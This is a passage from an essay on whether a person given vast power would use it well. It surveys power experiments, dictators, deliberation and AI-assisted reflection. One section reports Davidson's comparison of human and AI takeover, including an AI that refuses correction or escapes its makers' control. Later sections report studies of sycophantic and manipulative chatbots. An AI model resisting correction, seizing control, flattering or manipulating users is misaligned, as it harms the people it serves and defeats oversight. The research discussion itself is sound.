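This all applies to people who follow a value system exactly, and few people do. According to a survey that Althaus and colleagues cite, 40% of members of the Chinese Communist Party believe in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism. They also note that fanatical movements contain conformists and cynical opportunists as well as true believers.

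People can behave better or worse than their theories would suggest. Some followers of communism, which aimed at a society without exploitation, built labour camps. Brian Tomasik has defended a view close to threshold negative utilitarianism, but he has also argued at length for compromise with people who want other things. Althaus and colleagues named him as one of two examples of very kind people who would be very unlikely to want a violent coup and no good at carrying one out. Zhu's remark about the naive negative utilitarian is a fair warning about the theory, but it would be a mistake to treat everyone who holds the theory as a potential mass murderer.

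Nobody has seen how gentle negative utilitarians would behave with the power to act on their beliefs. One of them may not try to destroy the world because he couldn't bear to kill anyone, because he doubts his theory, or only because he knows he would fail. His conduct today looks the same in all three cases, and even he may not know which reason applies.

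## What happens to people who are given power: experiments and history

A person's behaviour without power may reveal little about how they would use it, so it helps to study people who have had some. Psychologists can give volunteers a small amount of power at random and see what changes. Historians can study people who ruled hundreds of millions, but few of those rulers gained power by chance, and whatever helped them gain it may also explain what they did with it.

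### Small amounts of power, given at random

Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006), in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, tested whether power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. The researchers had volunteers write about a time when they had power over another person, or when another person had power over them, and expected the memory to bring back the feeling. They didn't give anyone actual power. In one experiment, the volunteers then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. Those who had remembered being powerful were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them.

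In another experiment, 42 students did the same writing task and then read a story in which they and a colleague had a bad meal at an expensive restaurant recommended by the colleague's friend. The colleague emailed the friend to say it was marvellous. The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way of knowing. The students then rated how sincere the friend would think the message was. Those who had remembered having power gave an average rating of 3.74, compared with 4.84 for the others, so they seemed more inclined to assume that the friend knew what they knew. The gap was 0.77 standard deviations, which would make the average person in the powerful group more self-centred than about 78% of the other group.

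The effect nearly disappeared when Ebersole et al. (2016) repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people, as part of a large project to check well-known findings. The two averages were 3.75 and 3.80, a gap of 0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.10), compared with 0.77 in the original. The effect was statistically significant in the predicted direction in only about one in twenty of the participating samples. If the true effect is 0.03, a researcher would need roughly 35,000 volunteers for an 80% chance of detecting it, so an experiment with 42 could have found it only by luck. If the original effect had held for people in general, it would have been a serious problem for anyone hoping to give a considerate person much more power.

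The forehead experiment hasn't replicated much better. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated it in person and then in adapted form with American and British volunteers online. Only the online Americans' results leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect, and its confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.33 is too wide to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

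Lammers et al., a group that includes Galinsky, suggest an explanation. They found that the effect of remembering power depends on how easily the memory comes to mind, so the method may work on some groups of people and not on others. Ebersole et al. had found no bigger effect in people who wrote longer essays, but length is only a rough guide to how easily a memory comes to mind. Even if Lammers et al. are right about the method, these experiments mostly test the effect of remembering power, while an amplified person would actually have it.

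### Whether good character protects people

Katherine DeCelles and three colleagues asked in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012) whether the effect of power depends on who receives it. They measured moral identity, which is how important being caring, fair and generous is to a person's sense of self. In their experiment, 102 students wrote either about having power or about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, everyone lost out.

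Students who had written about an ordinary day took roughly 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Of those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and students with a strong one took about 5.5. A survey of 173 working adults found a similar pattern in how often people admitted to cheating their employers. This evidence suggests that power makes selfish people more selfish and decent people more decent, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to choose a decent person and give them more power.

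I would be a mistake to lean on it heavily, though.

Splitting 102 students by essay and by moral identity leaves only about 25 in each group, and the essay is the technique that failed in the restaurant experiment. Nobody seems to have repeated the study on a similar scale.

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and three colleagues made some volunteers leaders, who decided how much real money they and their followers would earn. Every leader could choose an option that paid the leader more but shrank the group's total. The researchers varied how many followers and how many options leaders had. In the first study, with 478 people, leaders with more followers took the selfish options more often, and so did leaders with more options.

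The second study followed 240 people through repeated decisions in a game. Volunteers who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. Leaders with a lot of power and high testosterone were the most corrupt. The testosterone result comes from one sample and may not hold up. The honesty result matters more here because it conflicts with the hopeful reading of DeCelles.

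The two studies measured different traits, so they may both be right. DeCelles's students also made one choice a few minutes after writing an essay, while Bendahan's leaders held power over real people and had time to get used to it. In that respect, Bendahan's game is the better model of amplification. But the sums were modest, and a leader who took the selfish option knew that nobody would go hungry as a result.

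The most famous experiment of this kind, the Stanford prison experiment, is much worse evidence. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University, and he stopped the experiment after six days because the guards had become cruel. For decades textbooks presented this as proof of what power does to ordinary people. Thibault Le Texier studied the experiment's archives and reported in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) that the organisers had told the guards how they wanted the prisoners treated, so the guards may have been acting at least partly out of obedience.

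### What the combined studies find

Dacher Keltner and two colleagues proposed in 2003 that power makes people pay more attention to rewards and act more freely, while a lack of it makes them watch for threats and hold back. Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), in *The approach-inhibition theory of power*, combined 1,712 results from 269,534 participants and concluded that the evidence supports this theory well. Power was linked more strongly to seeking rewards than to ignoring threats, and it affected behaviour mostly through people's emotions and less through their thinking. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) gives the example of the person at the head of the table, who speaks first and acts decisively while everyone else is more cautious.

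Boldness is different from corruption, because it can lead someone to end a war as well as start one. But someone who could do irreversible damage needs to notice threats, and power seems to make people slightly less likely to notice them. If this change comes mainly through emotion, the five-minute lecture that one of Alex Zhu's readers imagined might not help much, because a person can remember every word of a warning and no longer feel worried. The size of the effect is also somewhat uncertain, because combining studies does not remove their faults, and the restaurant experiment shows how exaggerated the result of a small published study can be. Bold people also get promoted, which may explain some of the link between power and boldness.

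*The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) combined 261 results from 154 papers to separate the effects of having power from those of feeling powerful. People who held more power tended to feel more powerful, and that feeling made them bolder and less restrained. But apart from that feeling, holding power made people more restrained. A plausible reason is that real positions of power come with responsibilities and with people watching. Someone given vastly greater power would feel powerful but be answerable to nobody, so the restraining effect might disappear while the emboldening one remained.

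Whether power makes people less kind is a separate question. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, looked at experiments that made people temporarily feel powerful or powerless and then measured helping, giving and cooperation. (This is a different Zhu from the one with the button.) Across 106 results from 14,871 people, they found no significant overall effect. The average hid a large difference, however:

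| Could other people see the behaviour? | Number of results | Effect of power on kindness, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10 | +0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 |
| No | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 |
| Not specified | 83 | −0.11 | −0.27 to 0.06 |

The table shows that people who felt powerful were more generous when others could see them, and perhaps less generous when nobody could. They also responded well to appeals that mentioned what they would gain by helping, but not to appeals that mentioned only the benefit to others.

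The pattern is suggestive, but the data are weak. The ten results for visible behaviour come from only four papers. Two pairs of experiments have identical group sizes and match exactly or almost exactly in other details, so a thesis and a later article may include the same participants. Several other entries in the list of studies pair a negative effect with an entirely positive confidence interval, which can't be right. The contrast between visible and hidden behaviour is well worth testing again, because an amplified person might have no audience whose opinion mattered.

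### Leaders who died in office

Evidence about larger amounts of power has to come from history, where it is hard to tell what a ruler caused. Countries often replace their leaders because things are going badly, so an improvement under the next leader might have happened anyway. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) by studying 57 leaders since the Second World War who died in office from natural causes or accidents. A heart attack or a plane crash can remove a leader at a time that has nothing to do with the economy. They compared each country's economic growth in the years before and after the death.

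They checked whether growth changed by more than usual, in either direction, after a leader's death, and found that it did. They couldn't rely on the average change because a death may replace a bad leader with a good one or the reverse, and the two effects would cancel out. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Over 20 years, that would make a country about 35% richer than it would otherwise have been.

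The effect came from autocracies and was strongest where a leader faced the fewest constraints. Jones and Olken detected no change in growth when democratic leaders died. This fits the worry about amplification, since a dictator's odd ideas don't have to get past a cabinet, a parliament and the courts, as a prime minister's do. Growth is an imperfect measure, though, because a country can get richer under a brutal ruler.

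In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, reasoning that luck often decides whether a bullet hits. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after assassins killed its autocrat than after they failed. So a single autocrat can keep a political system in place, and in the past his death has offered a way out, but someone with an amplified person's resources might not die.

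### Rule by one person

Political scientists call a dictatorship personalist when one man controls policy and appointments without sharing that control with a party or a group of officers. Saddam Hussein's Iraq is a standard example. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, who classified the autocracies that have existed since 1946, found that personalist regimes are less likely than other dictatorships to give way to democracy and more likely to end violently. Frantz and colleagues (2020) also found that repression tends to increase as a dictator takes more power for himself.

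In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks compared how often different kinds of autocracy start international conflicts. Personalist dictators started more than civilian regimes in which other members of the elite could remove the leader, and those regimes were about as peaceful as democracies. She argues that this is because nobody can punish a personalist dictator for starting a foolish war, and because the men who become one are often unusually ambitious and have already found that violence works. Her comparison can't fully separate the first reason, which would apply to anybody given such power, from the second, which would apply only to the kind of person who seizes it.

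China's Great Leap Forward shows how one leader's unchecked mistake can grow. In the late 1950s Mao Zedong forced farmers into huge communes, and officials who were afraid to disappoint him exaggerated the harvests. In July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter about the problems. Mao dismissed Peng and began a campaign against anyone who agreed with him. The famine, which went on for about two more years, killed tens of millions of people. Mao had not intended to starve anyone, but his mistaken beliefs were hard to correct because he could punish people who challenged them.

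He eventually retreated from the policy, partly because colleagues took over economic decisions and the country could not feed itself. A ruler with vastly greater power would not depend on colleagues or harvests, so these pressures would not force him to change course.

### People who gave power up

Zhu's critic expected many amplified people to hand the power back. A few rulers have done something like this, but such cases are rare, which is partly why they are remembered.

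Sulla made himself dictator of Rome in 82 BC, after winning a civil war, with no time limit on his office. He published lists of enemies whom anybody could kill for a reward. Then he rewrote the constitution, restored ordinary elections and retired to the country. Much of his constitution lasted only about ten years. Julius Caesar, who later made himself dictator for life, reportedly said that Sulla's resignation showed he didn't understand the basics of politics.

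George Washington resigned command of the American army in 1783, the year some of his officers, angry with Congress, considered threatening it, and he left the presidency in 1797 after two terms. He never came close to absolute power over the country, but he had nearly absolute power over the people he enslaved and kept it until he died, although his will freed those he owned.

The third case supports the critic best. Jigme Singye Wangchuck became king of Bhutan in 1972, when he was 16, and inherited almost complete authority. In 1998 he handed the daily running of the government to a cabinet and let parliament remove the king by a two-thirds vote. He then had a constitution drafted, and in 2006 he abdicated, before the country's first parliamentary elections, though many of his subjects asked him not to. But in the early 1990s, while he still held that authority, around 100,000 Nepali-speaking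 people fled or were driven out of Bhutan.

These cases show that people can give up great power when nobody is forcing them to, but also that they can do terrible things first, or give up one kind of power and keep another. None of the three had to give up the chance to end every disease, as a kind person giving up Zhu's button would.

### Who gets absolute power

Sulla and Mao fought for their positions, while Jigme Singye Wangchuck inherited his. People who seize power are not a random sample, so how a ruler gained power affects how much we can infer from that ruler about anyone else.

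Suppose that 1% of people have a harmful trait that makes them 20 times as likely to seize power. In a population of 100,000, 1,000 people have the trait and 99,000 don't. If one in every 1,000 people without the trait seizes power, that is 99 people. The rate among those with the trait is 20 in 1,000, which is 20 people. So 20 of the 119 people who seize power, or about 17%, have the trait.

| How much likelier the trait makes seizing power | Share of those who seize power who have the trait |
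|---|---|
| No likelier | 1% |
| 5 times | 5% |
| 20 times | 17% |
| 100 times | 50% |

A factor of 20 is plausible because people usually reach the top in stages. If the trait makes someone about 1.8 times as likely to win each of five successive struggles, the advantage multiplies to nearly 20. Ruthlessness could easily help that much in a violent party, though it might hardly help at all in a village council.

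Even in this example, 83% of those who seize power don't have the trait. Some of them will do harm anyway, perhaps because power changed them or because they were wrong about something important. So selection doesn't explain all the crimes of dictators. But history does make power look more dangerous than it would be for a randomly chosen person, and Zhu's button can name anybody. The record of dictators is a much better guide to what happens when someone gains overwhelming power by outmanoeuvring everyone else than when a careful committee chooses a retired schoolteacher, particularly if the committee can screen out the trait.

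### Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover

The selection effect is central to Tom Davidson's argument in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which compares two disasters, an AI system seizing control of the world and a person using AI to do so. Davidson leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad, though he calls the piece a rough research note and says he is less confident than usual in its methods.

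Davidson begins by comparing the average person with the average AI system. Evolution favored ancestors who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still often gain from behaving badly because nobody can watch them all the time. Companies train AI systems to be helpful and kind, and can monitor them far more closely. Davidson thinks the systems of early 2025 were already nicer, more patient and more honest than most people. He also expects that an AI able to seize the world would have to be extremely clever and would avoid stupid, damaging errors, and he considers this a very big advantage. He grants that a human who followed an AI's advice could avoid those errors too.

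But we should compare an AI that would seize power with a human who would, since the average AI or human isn't the one to worry about. Davidson raises an argument against his own conclusion. We know roughly how human values vary, since most people like friendship, games and love. We know much less about what a future AI might value, so the range of possibilities is wider and the worst of them are worse.

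An example with invented numbers shows how AIs could have better values than humans on average, but worse values among those who seize power. Suppose human values score 0 on average, where higher is better, with a standard deviation of 1, and AI values score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If both follow a normal distribution and only those scoring below −2 seize power, the humans who seize it average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6.

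Davidson thinks this picture is partly wrong, because whether someone seizes power depends less on their ultimate goals than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. An AI might want good things for everyone and still refuse to let humans stop it from providing them. Its takeover would show that its makers had failed to make it accept correction, but would be only moderate evidence that its values were bad. In the extreme case, where seizing power had nothing to do with values, the AIs in the example would still average 1 and the humans 0.

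Human values also vary a great deal, and Davidson expects a person who seized the world to be self-obsessed and to have dark traits. Such a person might torture people out of revenge or for pleasure, which an AI with strange goals would have no reason to do. But he also notes that people with dark traits often behave badly because it is useful to them. A ruler with secure power and enough wealth for everyone would have less to gain by mistreating people, so he might start to behave better.

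History can't settle this last point, because dictators have hardly ever been safe. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and members of their own regimes had removed 205 of them. A dictator in that position has practical reasons to terrify his colleagues. A ruler with secure power would not have those reasons, but he would also lose practical reasons to treat some people well, such as needing soldiers to fight and farmers to grow food. Secure power would therefore probably do more to improve a ruler who was cruel out of fear than one who enjoyed cruelty.

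Davidson's optimism about AI has a similar weakness, because he was judging systems that had never had power over anyone. He also warns that future systems may spend most of their training on automated tasks such as programming, which reward getting things done rather than kindness. An AI with drives of that kind could waste most of the future without being cruel. One reader objected that almost no competent human wants humanity to go extinct, while an AI that had escaped its makers' control might pursue goals that cause extinction as a side effect. If extinction is the main concern, that seems a strong reason to fear the AI more, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a human or an AI would be worse for people living under permanent rule.

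### What experiments and history can each tell us

Experiments can show that power causes a change in people because they assign it at random, but the amounts of power are tiny. The leaders in Bendahan's experiment controlled a few people's earnings for a short time, and an effect found there might grow with more power, level off or reverse. History includes people who controlled whole countries for decades, but most of them sought that control, and their circumstances differed in many other ways. Rulers' unexpected deaths help with only part of this problem, because they show that it matters who rules but not whether ruling made that person worse.

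Hereditary monarchs come closest to combining the advantages of experiments and history, since birth gave them power whether or not they were suited to it. They also provide some indirect evidence about the effects of intelligence, which no experiment on power has increased in its subjects and no ruler has been able to increase in themselves. In *History's Masters* (2020), Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer studied European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century. Inbreeding made some heirs much less capable than others, for reasons unrelated to how their countries were doing. States did better under more capable monarchs, but only where no parliament could check them.

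One measure of doing better was gaining territory, which usually meant taking it from somebody else. The more capable kings were better at getting what kings wanted, but territorial gains don't show whether their aims were any better. The kings also varied in ability only within the ordinary human range.

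## Experiments on whether reflection improves moral judgement

The rulers in the historical record had a few decades at most to reconsider their aims. Someone who thought a quadrillion times faster could take as long as they liked, and many people who are hopeful about amplification assume that, with that much time, a selfish or cruel person would eventually notice what was wrong with their values and change them. Zhu worried that most people would only reason themselves further into error.

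Nobody can test a million years of thought, but researchers have studied people who think about morality for a living, students who have just had an ethics class, citizens who deliberate together for a weekend, and people who talk a question over with a chatbot. Most of these studies measure whether people changed their minds, which is much easier to measure than whether they reasoned better.

### Philosophers and the order of the questions

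If reflection makes moral judgement more reliable, irrelevant details should sway professional philosophers less than they sway other people. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) by varying which of two versions of the trolley problem people saw first. In both versions, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the switch case, somebody can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the push case, somebody can stop it only by pushing one person into its path.

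People's opinions of pushing are fairly fixed, but their opinions of the switch are not. Someone who has just condemned pushing tends to condemn the switch as well, whereas someone who has just approved of the switch usually still condemns pushing. The order therefore affects how many people rate the two actions as equally good or bad, as figures from Schwitzgebel (2011) show:

| Group | Rated them equally, switch first | Rated them equally, push first |
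|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophy PhDs with competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The philosophers were no steadier than anyone else. The effect was even slightly larger among the ethicists, though that could easily be chance.

Many philosophers explain the difference between the cases with the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reported that 62% of philosophers who saw the switch case first later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the pushing case first. The philosophers seemed to be choosing a principle to fit judgements that the order had already influenced. This tendency would be alarming in someone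 with the power to reorganise the world according to their principles, but a later study did not replicate the effect, finding figures of 59% and 62% respectively.

In the later study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried hard to eliminate the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine the case in different words, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This half took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case compared with 49.

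The extra thought changed some opinions. Of the people told to reflect, 39% rated the two actions equally, compared with 54% of the rest. But it did not detectably reduce the influence of the order. The order also had no less influence on philosophers who knew the trolley problem well, considered themselves experts on it, or said they already had a stable opinion.

The study found a similar weakness when only the wording changed. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme will certainly save 200, and another has a one in four chance of saving all 800. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but 79% did when the same options were described in terms of deaths, compared with 43% and 83% of other academics. One defence of these answers is that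 people may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the safe option more attractive. But that reading should have produced the same pattern in the second case people saw, where their answers were much closer to an even split.

Critics have raised other objections, and Schwitzgebel (2015) answered several on his blog. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood pointed out that the order in which we see things also affects perception, yet people still trust their eyes. Schwitzgebel replied that the size of the effects is what matters, and that his moral cases typically shifted 10–20% of opinions. Regina Rini found it strange that experts showed the effect at all. Peter Singer, for example, has argued for decades that we should help distant strangers, so he would remember his answer if asked. Rini suspected that the philosophers who changed their answers had never settled on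 one, which would do little harm if they also didn't claim reliable intuitions. In the 2015 study, however, people who claimed stable opinions were just as easily swayed. Rini answered that few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable, so the question may not have identified the people whose opinions were stable.

A more recent study, Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, had slightly more favourable results for philosophers. The researchers tested five kinds of misleading wording on moral philosophers and laypeople, after publicly committing to an analysis plan. In one case, a man can make loud noises to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople were more willing to say he should do it when the question mentioned the five being saved than when it mentioned the fisherman being killed. Philosophers showed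 no significant effect here, though they did in the disease case. One of the researchers later acknowledged that the laypeople's result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Across all five cases, the wording affected philosophers less than laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These experiments added less than a minute of reflection to each answer, so the finding that years of training made so little difference is more relevant. An amplified person would also meet moral problems in some order, and the first few might influence their judgements of the rest. Thinking longer wouldn't necessarily help if they couldn't detect the influence. But they would have time to work through the same problems in thousands of different orders and see which conclusions didn't depend on the order, which no philosopher can do in one career.

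### Whether ethicists behave better

Reflection might improve what people do even if it doesn't make their intuitions steadier. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reports a survey of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields about their opinions and conduct. The groups differed most in their opinions. Among the ethicists, 60% said it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors.

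Ethicists also thought professors should give more to charity. The researchers promised half of the people they contacted a $10 donation to charity for each completed survey, and the response rate among ethicists was 59% both with and without the promise.

*The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014) combined 17 measures of conduct, some from surveys and some from direct observation. The researchers had counted missing library books, sent professors emails that seemed to come from students, and noted who let the door slam in conference rooms. On average, ethicists did the worse thing 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%. Ethicists were also no more likely to act on their own stated opinions. Surveys of professors in German-speaking countries and China have since found broadly similar results, though the German-speaking ethicists were more often vegetarian.

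Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, argue that their finding that ethicists behave no better than other professors challenges the idea that intellectual reasoning has much power over moral life. It does, but ethicists were not assigned to their careers at random. Perhaps some took up ethics because right and wrong did not come naturally to them, and would have behaved worse without it. The measures also involve only small temptations. The researchers say they have not tested whether ethicists are better at resisting false ideologies and authority, which would matter far more in someone with absolute power.

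The results suggest that a person could reach better opinions through reflection without changing how they act. An amplified person who did this would lack the will to act on their conclusions, which reflective competence requires.

### An ethics class that changed what students ate

The best evidence that moral teaching can change conduct comes from *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020), an experiment with 1,332 students in California. One group read an article against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article about giving to charity. Each group could also watch a related video. Schwitzgebel, who knew how ethicists behaved, predicted no detectable effect on what the students ate. Cokelet and Singer, who had both taught the subject, predicted that students would buy less meat.

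The researchers then examined 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group. The students did not know anyone would look at their purchases, so they were not trying to please their teachers.

Everyone who taught the classes on meat in the first study was a vegetarian, so either the video or the instructors could have been responsible for the effect. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) repeated the experiment with 730 students and mostly meat-eating instructors. *Yep, It Replicates!* (Schwitzgebel, 2021) reports that the share of all purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23% among students in the classes on meat and hardly changed among other students. It fell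 from 30% to 21% among those who saw the video and from 30% to 25% among those who did not, though thealler drop was only just statistically significant. Students whose instructors ate meat also bought less of it.

Fifty minutes of discussion changed people's diets, though decades of professional ethics apparently do not. One possible explanation is that the effect wears off. The researchers estimate that it lasts between several weeks and a few months, so ethicists may also have changed their diets after their first class and then gradually returned to their old habits.

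The experiment shows that moral argument can change behaviour, but it doesn't show that the students reasoned well. Instructors presented both sides, but all the assigned reading argued for one side. The researchers chose meat partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that people in rich countries should eat less factory-farmed meat. Anyone who shares that opinion will consider the result an improvement. But a gifted writer with a bad argument might have changed the students' purchases just as much, and the experiment couldn't distinguish that from the effect of a good argument.

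### Deliberation in groups

Other people can point out mistakes that a person would miss alone. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative group of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them question experts and discuss the issues in small groups, and then survey them again. In America in One Room, a deliberative poll held near Dallas in September 2019, more than 500 voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of more than 800 answered the same questions without attending.

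James Fishkin and colleagues (2021) reported in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that the Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them and came to dislike each other less. Support among Republicans for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the country fell from 79% to 40%, and support among Democrats for a government savings bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21%. The control group changed much less. About a year later, attendees still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote.

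These are large changes for one weekend, and they occurred in both parties, so the organisers probably weren't just pushing everyone to the left or the right. The participants may well have learned something, but they may also have become more moderate because it is awkward to hold an extreme opinion in front of a friendly stranger who disagrees with it. Extreme proposals are often bad, but some that were once considered extreme, such as abolishing slavery, were right.

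Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried to produce agreement within small groups in Britain without a meeting. They built a system at Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each group member privately wrote an opinion on a question. A language model drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the best overall support. The members then criticised it, and the system revised it.

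In one experiment, the researchers also asked a person to write statements for each group, and members preferred the machine's version 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process, and the revised statements took account of minority criticisms as well as the majority's views. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine would do better than a skilled diplomat.

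The system is designed to write statements that people will accept, and it doesn't check whether the claims in them are true. If all five members of a group believe the same falsehood, they may readily accept a statement that repeats it. In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues suggest that such tools could also supply trustworthy information, which would address part of the problem. Getting people to take part may be harder. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found that they were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI than one run by humans, and expected the one with AI to be worse.

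The people in these experiments were also equals, whereas an amplified person could overrule any citizens' assembly they convened.

### Reflection with an AI's help

Dai worried that even a well-meaning AI could mislead someone who asked it for help improving their values, for example by sincerely offering persuasive but mistaken moral arguments. The AI needn't start with a false theory for this to happen. Suppose it learns from experience which explanations its user finds enlightening. If those are the flattering ones, the AI will gradually learn to flatter, and both will think the conversations are going well. After a few years, the user's values may have changed a great deal without anybody intending it.

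In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Dai argued that deliberate manipulation would be easier to carry out than to prevent. An AI trying to change somebody's values can check whether they have changed and try something else if they haven't. Protecting the person requires an AI to first distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody has a good test for that. A person could avoid manipulation by cutting off all contact with others, but would also lose the conversations that help people grow morally.

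*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. Donating, like buying less meat, is a real change in behaviour, but it doesn't show that the donor understands the charity any better.

In an earlier and much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training made some models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue added up to 27%. The models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A listener who took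 a large number of factual claims as a sign of good reasoning would often have trusted a less accurate model.

Conspiracy theories make a better test than policy questions because most of them are false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker judged 99.2% of a sample of the chatbot's claims true. The participants ended up closer to the truth, apparently because of evidence.

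However, the same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against theories that people were unsure about, and the chatbots were about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it. So the people in the first study may have been lucky that their chatbot argued for the truth, rather than especially good at judging evidence. But when the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. A rule like that would give someone reflecting with an AI some protection, at least on questions of fact. It would help less with moral questions, where true statements can still badly mislead a person who hears only one side.

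Flattery changes people's judgement less noticeably than argument does. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than other people did, including when users described deceiving or harming somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives, those given a flattering chatbot became surer they were in the right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the chatbot more.

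*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Steve Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar from three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones very biased.

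No one knows who was in the right in the quarrels Cheng studied, but the experiment can still show that flattery harmed people's judgement. The researchers assigned chatbots at random, so about the same proportion of each group should have been in the wrong. The flattered group became more confident that they were right without better grounds for it. Some of them probably were right, but their confidence was no longer a good guide to whether they were.

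This would be worse for a person with vastly greater power, since the people around them would have the same reasons to flatter that Mao's officials had. If the powerful person prefers advisers who agree with them and considers those advisers unbiased, more reflection could make them steadily more certain of their initial beliefs.

### Agreement and improvement

Several of these studies treat growing agreement as a success. It often is, particularly for people who have to live together, but people can come to agree without getting closer to the truth. Suppose five people estimate how many of every 1,000 prisoners are innocent. They guess 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, then talk it over and all settle on 30. If the true number is 30, their average error falls from 12 to zero. If it is 60, their average error stays at 30.

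Moral agreement also depends on who takes part. Slaveholders and moderate opponents of slavery who deliberated for a weekend in 1850 might have come to like each other more and agreed on a compromise that left millions enslaved. Agreement is better evidence when people start with different opinions, think independently and have different blind spots. An amplified person reflecting alone provides no such evidence, even if they reach the same conclusion many times.

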